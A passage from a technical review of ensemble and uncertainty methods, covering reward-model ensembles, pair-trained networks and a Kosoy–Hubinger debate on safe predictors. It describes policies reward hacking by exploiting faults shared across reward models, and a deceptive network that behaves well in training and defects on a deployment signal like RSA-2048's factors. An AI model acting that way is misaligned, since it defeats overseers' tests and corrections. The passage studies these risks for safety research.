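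Average accuracy can also improve while a dangerous error remains. Suppose ten of the 50,000 images in a pool show a hazard that every committee member confidently classifies as harmless. The disagreement scores for these images are close to zero, so committee-based querying may select 20,000 images for labeling without including any of the ten. A random sample of 20,000 would include four of them on average and would miss all ten only about 0.6% of the time. In a test set of 10,000 images with the same proportion of hazards, the error would lower accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, far less than the variation between training runs.

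In practice, the user may not know even the average accuracy. Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, note that a deployed learner gets only one attempt and has no separate evaluation set. The labels it requests are not representative of the data, so accuracy on them is a biased estimate. Kottke and colleagues reviewed existing corrections for this bias and found none reliable. With a random sample of 1,000 labelled inputs, the user could measure an accuracy of 90% to within about two percentage points, but that is twice as many labels as BALD saved in Gal and colleagues' work on handwritten digits.

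## Ensembles of reward models under optimization

A committee of reward models faces a harder test than the committees in the benchmark experiments, where nobody produced the images or texts to get a good result from the committee. A reward model is a network that scores the outputs of another model, called the policy. Engineers train the reward model on human comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two outputs, and then train the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. In the usual formula, a person prefers the first output with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the first score minus the second. An output that leads by one point is preferred 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points is preferred 88% of the time.

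Training a model to maximize a reward model's score reinforces any output that the reward model overrates. The result is known as reward hacking, or as over-optimization when the score keeps rising while real quality falls. This training resembles an adaptive attack on a classifier, but without a limit on how far outputs may move from ordinary ones. Disagreement between several reward models could be used to choose which outputs people should compare next, or to lower the scores of suspicious outputs.

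### Choosing which outputs people compare

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players using people's comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. They trained three reward predictors, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. The system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people those on which the predictors varied most. In an ablation, they replaced this selection with random choice. They called selection by disagreement a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, later summarized the ablation as showing that selection by disagreement improved performance in about three quarters of the tasks. Each result was an average of only three or five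 runs.

Gleave and Irving then tried the idea on language models. They copied one pretrained network of 417 million weights, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on its own random half of the human comparisons of summaries. To choose each comparison to label, they drew 16 candidates and picked the one on which the copies' predictions varied most. After 4,096 labels, neither this rule nor two others had done better than random selection.

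Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. The average probabilities were well calibrated, but disagreement was a poor guide to which comparisons the ensemble got wrong. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained network. They did not test this by pretraining several networks, and they studied only one task.

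Other studies have also found small or inconsistent gains from selecting queries by disagreement. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), it helped on some robot tasks and made no difference on others. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) used comparisons from six people for a simulated maze task. Disagreement did slightly worse than random selection when the learner chose from one person's 100 comparisons, and slightly better when it chose from all 600. In *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain clips gave a modest gain in simulated control, but how much behaviour each query covered mattered more.

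*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection of comparison pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For four models with up to seven billion weights, selection brought no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Selection did prevent some collapses. With one judge, training on random pairs lowered Gemma-2B's accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs, while selection left it unchanged. The selection rule used one model's uncertainty, so these results are only indirect evidence about committees.

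*AERO* (2026) uses a committee to send the prompts with the highest vote entropy to a trusted source, and lets the ensemble label the rest. This saves trusted labels where the members agree and are right. If they agree on a wrong label, however, the policy trains on it without a check from the trusted source.

### Lowering the score when members differ

An ensemble can also score outputs more cautiously than its average does. The worst-case rule uses the lowest score from any member. Another rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose five reward models score three answers to the same prompt, and only the first answer is good:

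| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Bad, one model overrates it | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Bad, all models overrate it | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

Of the first two answers, the average ranks the bad one higher, while both cautious rules rank the good one higher. All three rules rank the third answer highest. The worst-case rule prevents overrating only if at least one member doesn't overrate the answer, which is the coverage condition again. Both cautious rules also lower the score of an excellent answer that one member underrates, whereas the asking imitator would query a person.

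### Tests with an artificial judge

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues replaced human raters with a seven-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labelled the training comparisons and later scored the results. They fine-tuned five much smaller reward models from the same pretrained network, varying only the random initialization of the final layer and the order of the data. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

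Coste and colleagues first tested best-of-n, in which the policy generates n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the average single reward model by up to about 75% with reversed labels, and by about 30% without them. The cautious rules showed no over-optimization, but the plain average did when labels were reversed. The percentages are hard to interpret, because a reward score has no natural zero. In a direct comparison of answers, using reward models of 44 million weights and reversed labels, each of the three ensemble rules beat a single reward model on about 58% of prompts.

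The second test used reinforcement learning to train the policy. The cautious rules reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original policy stopped it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered answer quality. With reversed labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold during training on the plain average, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the plain average was exploiting the errors of individual members.

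### Different pretraining and shared faults

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion directly in *Helping or Herding?*. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five networks from scratch with different random seeds, which also gave each network a different sample of text. They then fine-tuned each network five times on human comparisons, producing 25 reward models per size for each task. These models had almost the same accuracy on familiar data. Comparisons determine only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so one model's scores could all be five points higher than another's. To make the lowest score across models meaningful, they added a small penalty that keeps the scores in each pair centred on zero.

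The models differed more when they were used to select outputs. With the largest models, the best of 64 summaries gained 2.21 points over a random summary when scored by the model that chose it. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. Ensemble members that share a pretrained network therefore detect only about half of the overestimate that differently pretrained members detect.

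Ensembles of five reward models reflected this difference. A larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original policy 85.3% of the time for single reward models, 87.3% for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% for ensembles with different pretraining seeds, when the ensembles averaged their scores. Using the lowest score instead gave 88.3% with different pretraining seeds, so this more cautious rule did not improve on averaging here.

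Reinforcement learning subjected the ensembles to stronger optimization. The table shows the larger model's average score for helpful dialogue when the smallest reward models guided training. A lower penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point.

| Penalty | Single reward model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
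| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Ensembling reward models with different pretraining delayed over-optimization and made it less severe, but the ensemble still scored lower at the lowest penalty than at the middle one. With larger reward models, the scores of these ensembles did not drop at the lowest penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found faults that every member of the ensemble rewarded. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the source, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the outputs into regions where all the reward models make the same extrapolation errors.

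### How both results can be right

Both groups found that ensembles did better than single reward models, and Coste and colleagues also saw some over-optimization under reinforcement learning. Their conclusions differ mainly because they measured different things. Coste and colleagues used an artificial judge, the gold model, whose preferences were correct by definition. If it favoured long answers and every ensemble member learned to do the same, this would not count as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the trained policy's outputs with the human data, which can expose such a fault. They also used a second judge that had not been trained on that data, and it revealed more reward hacking than the first.

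The reversed labels may also have favoured ensembles. With these labels, members disagreed much more at the start, so more of their error probably differed from member to member. Averaging and cautious scoring can reduce this kind of error.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, expressed the distinction mathematically. Suppose each of J members has an error c + u, where c is common to all of them and u is specific to each. If these parts are independent,

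variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u)(J − 1)/J.

A five-member ensemble with Var(c) = 0.25 and Var(u) = 1 has an error variance of 0.45 and a disagreement of 0.8. Swapping the two values cuts disagreement to a quarter of that, 0.2, but more than doubles the error variance, to 1.05.

Afrin and Shihab also proved that the members' scores alone can't reveal the error common to all members. If every member scores long answers two points too high, the scores are the same as if long answers really were two points better. Only outside evidence, such as a human judgement or an exact test of the answer, can distinguish these cases. But noise in a single outside judge looks like this shared error. Two judges with independent errors would avoid this problem.

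If the errors are Gaussian, the best of K answers is overrated on average by at most √(2v ln K), where v is the variance of the ensemble average's error, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. In the first example, with 64 answers, this limit is 3.2 points for one reward model, 1.9 for five and 1.4 for an unlimited number. With 12,500 answers, the limit is 2.2 even for an unlimited number of models. A rare kind of answer that every member greatly overrates could violate the assumption about the errors. For a search that adapts, the assumption must also hold at each step, given everything the search has already found. Reinforcement learning may break it by concentrating on outputs that score too high.

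*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a convergence rate for averages of reward models drawn from a distribution of training runs. Averaging more runs removes the variation between them, but not an error that occurs in every run.

### Cheaper ensembles and newer defences

Pretraining five networks takes a lot of computation, so most recent designs share one network. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three output heads on one network performed about as well as three full reward models, again according to an artificial judge. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with their own low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights inside the network) resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in a linear head. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a system for collecting comparisons, freezes the pretrained network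 and trains only small heads. Like Rosenfeld and Garg's critic, these heads can't use information that the frozen network discards. They save computation but lose the pretraining diversity that helped most in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

Other recent work uses disagreement to find weaknesses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) treats strong disagreement between reward models as a sign that an output is unlike the training data, and uses such outputs to train more robust reward models. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) makes disagreement part of a two-player game in which one player constructs alternatives to the other's answers. Neither method can detect a fault that all the reward models share.

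*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) makes the claim in its title about the worst-case rule applied to several DPO policies. The derivation treats the reward implied by each policy as an independent estimate of the true reward, but biases in the human labels or the shared pretrained network would make the errors in these estimates dependent.

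*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tests this directly on school mathematics problems with known answers. Several models evaluated each solution, and the policy trained on their combined score. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the score kept rising. The policy had found patterns of reasoning that most evaluators accepted even though the solutions were wrong. Recent work reduces the computation that ensembles need and finds new uses for disagreement, but it does not overturn the finding that ensembles do not correct faults that their members share.

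### Labels collected during training

New human labels can correct a shared fault if people see the outputs that contain it. In another ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, which worked worse than collecting them throughout. In Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Coste and colleagues collected all their comparisons in advance and left open whether ensembles would help as much with continued labelling.

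Random selection has an advantage here, because training makes a fault common when it raises the reward. If half of the policy's answers contain unnecessary lists, a random sample of ten will include at least one such answer 99.9% of the time, even if every reward model gives lists high scores. The person comparing the answers must still recognize the lists as a fault.

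## Whether one trained network holds hypotheses that can be compared

Running several networks multiplies the computation, and the networks often share the same errors. It would be simpler if one network contained competing hypotheses that engineers could read out. But gradient descent returns one set of weights, which give one prediction for each input. It doesn't provide a list of competing hypotheses, their posterior weights, or a record of which ones predicted earlier data correctly, so the minimum rule of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda has no set of hypotheses to take a minimum over.

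In the comments on michaelcohen's post, Kosoy nevertheless gave a reason to think that an efficient program can consider several hypotheses. She pointed out that a malign hypothesis, which predicts well in order to deceive later, must be an efficient program that is aware of two possibilities, itself and the world it is attacking. Christiano replied that such a program may consider only a short list of hypotheses. A safe learner needs a distribution broad enough to include all plausible ones, and he doubted that anyone knew how to write an efficient algorithm for that.

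### Two labels for the same input

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that predicts from an X-ray a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, with doctors split evenly. Or the network may be unable to tell apart two kinds of scan, one that clearly calls for a cast and one that clearly doesn't. This is the earlier contrast between a fair coin and a trick coin. If each scan appears only once, with one doctor's label, half the labels are yes in both cases, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two cases.

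A second, independent label for each scan separates ambiguous scans from clear ones, because two doctors always agree on a clear scan but agree on an ambiguous one half the time.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, built a training method on this difference. Their network predicts both labels and sees the first before it predicts the second. They call any use of the first label cheating, because a network that already has the right probabilities gains nothing from it. After training, nobody needs to supply a second label. The engineer shows the network its own answer y as if it were the first label, and calculates

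V = p(y) × [p(y after seeing y) − p(y)].

This is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for the ambiguous scan and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for the two clear kinds.

Johnson and colleagues proved that if the network's predictions for pairs are calibrated, V is the variance of the true probability among the inputs that the network doesn't distinguish. This gives a confidence interval for the true probability. For example, if the network gives a group of coins a 50% chance of heads and V is at most 0.0005, then at least 95% of those coins have a true probability within 0.1 of one half.

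For yes-or-no answers, a separate set of labelled pairs can correct V even if the network is badly calibrated. The calculation counts yes as 1 and no as 0, subtracts the network's probability of yes from each label in a pair, and multiplies the two differences. Because the labels are independent, the average product equals the squared error of the network's probability, with no contribution from the randomness of the labels. For fair coins rated at 50%, the product is 0.25 when the labels match and −0.25 when they don't, so it averages to zero. For trick coins also rated at 50%, it is always 0.25.

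### Tests of pair prediction

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which has labels from more than 50 people for each CIFAR-10 test image. The networks predicted what share of people would choose each label, and there were enough labels per image to know the true probabilities approximately. A harder version added extra classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares the variance each method estimated with its actual squared error, both summed over the classes. SNGP is a network design that includes an approximate Gaussian process.

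| Method | Standard: estimated | Standard: actual | Harder: estimated | Harder: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair-trained network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair-trained SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's disagreement stayed the same when its error nearly tripled, while the pair-trained networks' estimates rose with their errors. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so these results don't cover distribution shift.

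Another experiment resembles the task of the asking imitator. An agent can reach its goal faster by crossing a frozen lake, but one randomly placed patch is unsafe. The simulated human-like expert always knows where the patch is, while the network sees it only half the time. An ordinary imitator would learn to cross at random when it can't see the patch. Johnson and colleagues trained a network on pairs of expert paths across the same lake. They then divided the probability the network gave each path it proposed by the probability it gave that path after being shown it once. A ratio well below 1 shows that seeing an expert's choice would have given the network information it lacked. They accepted only paths with a ratio within 0.05 of 1. When the patch was hidden, the system rejected every path across the lake and kept only those around it.

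If the network is calibrated, at most 5% of the paths accepted this way are ones the expert would never take. That rate is an average over many lakes, and it is far too high when a mistake would be catastrophic.

The ratio also works for sentences, which may have a low probability only because there are many ways to say the same thing. A small language model trained on statements about the digits of π had not learned digit 2,506. It gave "Sure, that's six" a probability of 0.8%, which rose to 3.2% after it had seen the sentence, for a ratio of 0.25. The vaguer "That's an even number" had a ratio of 0.53. A calibrated network's ratio can never exceed 1, but this model's ratio sometimes exceeded 10,000 when the first sentence was malformed.

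### Spread without members

Two labels per scan are enough to estimate how widely the true probabilities vary, but not what they are. Suppose that in one group of scans, half have a 0.1 chance of a yes label and half have a 0.9 chance. In another group, 32% have a chance of 0, 36% have a chance of 0.5 and 32% have a chance of 1. Both groups have a mean of 0.5, a variance of 0.16 and two labels that match 82% of the time. If these probabilities came from rival hypotheses, the minimum rule would query with probability 0.8 for the first group and always for the second.

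More labels per input narrow this down. Ahdritz and colleagues call a predictor higher-order calibrated if the mixture of probabilities it predicts matches the actual mixture among the inputs it treats alike. They proved that k labels per input are enough to estimate the first k moments of that mixture (the averages of the probability, its square, its cube and so on). The two groups above have the same first three moments, so telling them apart takes four labels per input. For yes-or-no labels, the theorem limits the added error between the whole predicted mixture and the true one to 1/√k, on a scale where certain yes and certain no are 2 apart. Lowering that limit to 0.1 takes 100 labels per input, and lowering it to 0.01 takes 10,000. Some outcomes, such as what happens to a patient, occur only once and so provide only one label.

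A committee member is a rule that gives an answer for every input. Even a perfectly recovered mixture doesn't contain such rules, because its components are the true probabilities for different inputs that the network fails to distinguish. In the earlier example of red squares and blue circles, a learner might find from such mixtures that both red circles and blue squares are uncertain. It still wouldn't know that the colour rule and the shape rule give opposite answers on both, so it couldn't use one label for a red circle to decide which rule to drop.

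The pairs must also come from the inputs on which the hypotheses differ. Collecting more labels for familiar inputs can't rule out a hypothesis that has been right so far but will be wrong later. For the construction with a hidden coin flip, Young calculated that if one training input in 10,000 is of the unfamiliar kind, at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains on average after 7,800 examples. Young also points out that a network that hedges correctly passes every calibration check, so those checks can't show that it needs a different kind of data.

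### Gradient descent as a posterior sampler

Another argument is that ordinary training already performs Bayesian inference. Stochastic gradient descent calculates each step from a small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise makes the weights wander. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025), a review, concludes that people who train networks this way may be doing approximate Bayesian inference without realizing it. *MCMC* (2025), a tutorial, instead distinguishes ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which looks for a single best set of weights, from variants that add noise to sample the posterior.

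The mathematical basis for the claim is narrower than the review's wording suggests. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, studied training with a constant learning rate, the number that sets the size of each step. The weights move towards an optimum and then keep bouncing around it. If the steps are small, the noise is Gaussian and constant in that region, and the loss is close to quadratic there, the weights visited over a long time follow a Gaussian distribution. The learning rate determines its width. For a single weight, its variance matches the posterior's when

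learning rate = 2S / (N b²),

where S is the batch size, N is the number of examples and b² is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. With 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and b² = 1, the right rate is 0.004. A rate of 0.04 makes the variance ten times too large, although the data are the same.

These draws are successive states of one training run, and the finished network is only the last of them, so an engineer who wants to compare them has to save the weights during training. The draws also surround a single optimum, because the time needed to escape it typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it. In the CIFAR10 experiments on deep ensembles, snapshots of one run disagreed much less than independent runs did. Ordinary training also usually lowers the learning rate over time, so the weights settle at a point instead of continuing to sample.

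*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) adds that the process would match an established method of posterior sampling only if the gradient noise were the same everywhere, equally strong in every direction, and correctly scaled.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared how often training produced a function across many runs with that function's posterior probability. For each frequency estimate, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks to zero training error on binary classification tasks. They estimated the posterior probabilities with neural-network Gaussian processes. Frequency and probability correlated closely for several architectures and datasets, although details such as the batch size caused smaller differences. This supports Kosoy's suggestion that training from random starts gives something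 like draws from the posterior, and counts against the view that training always finds the single most probable hypothesis.

The result from Mingard and colleagues doesn't show that one training run contains a mixture. If each run is one draw, a finished network is one hypothesis, however well the whole collection of runs matches the posterior. Mingard and colleagues also identified a function by its labels on a fixed test set, so two networks with the same labels there counted as one function even if they would disagree on every unfamiliar input, which is where a cautious learner most needs to compare them.

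Dropout gets several predictions from one network, but their spread partly reflects the share of neurons the engineer chooses to switch off. For example, a model with one weight might be trained on examples whose answer is always 1, with the weight switched off half the time. Training sets the weight to 1, so the model predicts 0 and 1 equally often, whether it has seen ten examples or a million. A larger network can reduce this spread by sharing the answer among many neurons, but that reduction doesn't come from the evidence either.

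### Networks that learn from examples in their input

The case for an implicit mixture is stronger for a network that was trained on many tasks and adapts to a new one from examples in its input, without changing its weights. In language models, this is called in-context learning. Such a network can come close to the Bayesian mixture's prediction, but the members of Young's ensembles all converged on the same hedged answer, so comparing them provides no information.

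Comparing one network's predictions before and after an extra example can still reveal the conflict. In Young's construction, an unfamiliar label is yes with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on a hidden coin flip, so the first prediction is 0.5. Suppose the training tasks also include inputs that already show one unfamiliar label. After a yes, the coin has a 0.9 probability of having landed on the yes side, so the next prediction should be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The formula of Johnson and colleagues then gives V = 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, which is the variance between 0.9 and 0.1. If each label were instead a fair coin flip, the second prediction would stay at 0.5 and V would be 0. Young's networks saw only familiar labels in their input, so they would need this wider training first.

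Such a network can be treated as a mixture only if its current prediction equals the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by the probability it assigns to each answer, as a Bayesian learner's does. In the example, the prediction is 0.82 after a yes and 0.18 after a no, which average to the original 0.5. If a network moved to 0.82 after a yes and 0.3 after a no, the average would be 0.56, and no prior could produce those predictions. Passing this check would show that the predictions are consistent in one respect, but not that the implied prior includes the truth.

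A language model trained on ordinary text may raise the probability of any answer it has just seen, even the result of a fair coin toss, because people often repeat answers they have just given. This would look like evidence of a hidden conflict. Pair training avoids the problem by using answers that two sources gave independently.

### Training one network to abstain

A network might not need to reveal its hypotheses if training could teach it to query whenever they conflict. Kosoy proposed this in the thread under michaelcohen's post. The network would train on a great many synthetic worlds drawn from a prior, for example one that favours short programs with limited computing time. In each world it could either predict or query. A query would earn 0, and a prediction would earn

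1 − (1 − δ) × the largest value of (p + ε)/(q + ε) over all outcomes,

where p is the network's probability for an outcome, q is the true one, and δ and ε are small constants. The trainer knows q because the worlds are synthetic.

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, predicting 50% for a fair coin earns a reward of 0.1. If the coin has two heads, the same prediction gives tails a probability of 0.5 when its true probability is 0. The ratio for tails is then 0.51/0.01 = 51, so the reward is −44.9. The network does best by querying unless the chance of a two-headed coin is below about one in 450. The formula penalizes giving any outcome much more probability than it has, which the minimum rule also prevents. Kosoy said the exact formula was probably not quite right.

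Hubinger objected that nothing guarantees the trained network will aim for this reward. A deceptive network with some other aim could query whenever it should during training, because that helps it survive, and then give a harmful prediction later. The asking imitator avoids this problem because the true model must always approve.

Kosoy replied that the network's score is itself evidence, because one can compare it with the theoretical optimum and with the score for always querying. If the network runs in n synthetic worlds without a failure, and the real world comes from the same prior, the chance of a failure in deployment is on the order of 1/n. This is because, by symmetry, among n + 1 worlds drawn independently from one prior, the chance that the only failure occurs in the last is at most 1/(n + 1), whatever the network's objective. Reducing the risk to one in a million would take about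 a million test worlds, each run for as long as the intended use. Kosoy said this would require a prohibitive amount of computation, though not an exponential amount.

Hubinger answered that a deceptive network could wait for a signal that no test can reproduce. His example was the factors of RSA-2048, a published number so large that nobody could factor it. Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, but a trainer can't produce the right pair to see how the network reacts. Internet text would offer easier clues, such as the date or news about other AI systems.

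In Kosoy's proposal, however, the network would see no text from the real world during training. It would be trained on a series of random synthetic worlds, and she asked how it could distinguish deployment from another of these. Hubinger thought that no competitive system would be trained this way, because successful architectures exploit patterns specific to our world, and later training on real data would override what the network had learned from the synthetic worlds.

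Kosoy argued that a training process powerful enough to produce a mind that deliberately makes a false prediction should also be able to find a safe predictor. The deceptive mind must know that its prediction is false, and the same knowledge could tell the safe predictor when to abstain. Hubinger disagreed, because training searches locally. A network might contain only a simple instruction to find good strategies for some goal, and work out the deception while running. Almost any goal would then lead to good behaviour in training, whereas an honest network would have to encode the right goal in full, which he expected to be much harder to find. Kosoy replied that her reward function was not complicated, and that any program able to derive the deception could derive the safe predictor in the same way.

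They identified their main disagreement without settling that question. Kosoy argued that if realizability means the real world is effectively another draw from the training prior, the network can't distinguish deployment from training. Hubinger agreed that this definition puts the difficulty in realizability, and seriously questioned whether the assumption could hold in practice. If it holds, good test performance limits the risk even from a network with bad aims, but otherwise a network can pass every test and still behave differently in deployment.

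The assumption can also hold but be too weak to help. Suppose the real world has prior weight w, and the network fails in worlds with total weight f. We can be certain that the real world isn't one of them only if tests show that f is less than w. With w = 1/1024, about 3,070 tested worlds without a failure give 95% confidence that it is. With w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it takes about 4 × 10³⁰. The number of tests needed therefore grows with 1/w, like the number of queries in Christiano's hard case, rather than with ln(1/w), as a mixture's total error does.
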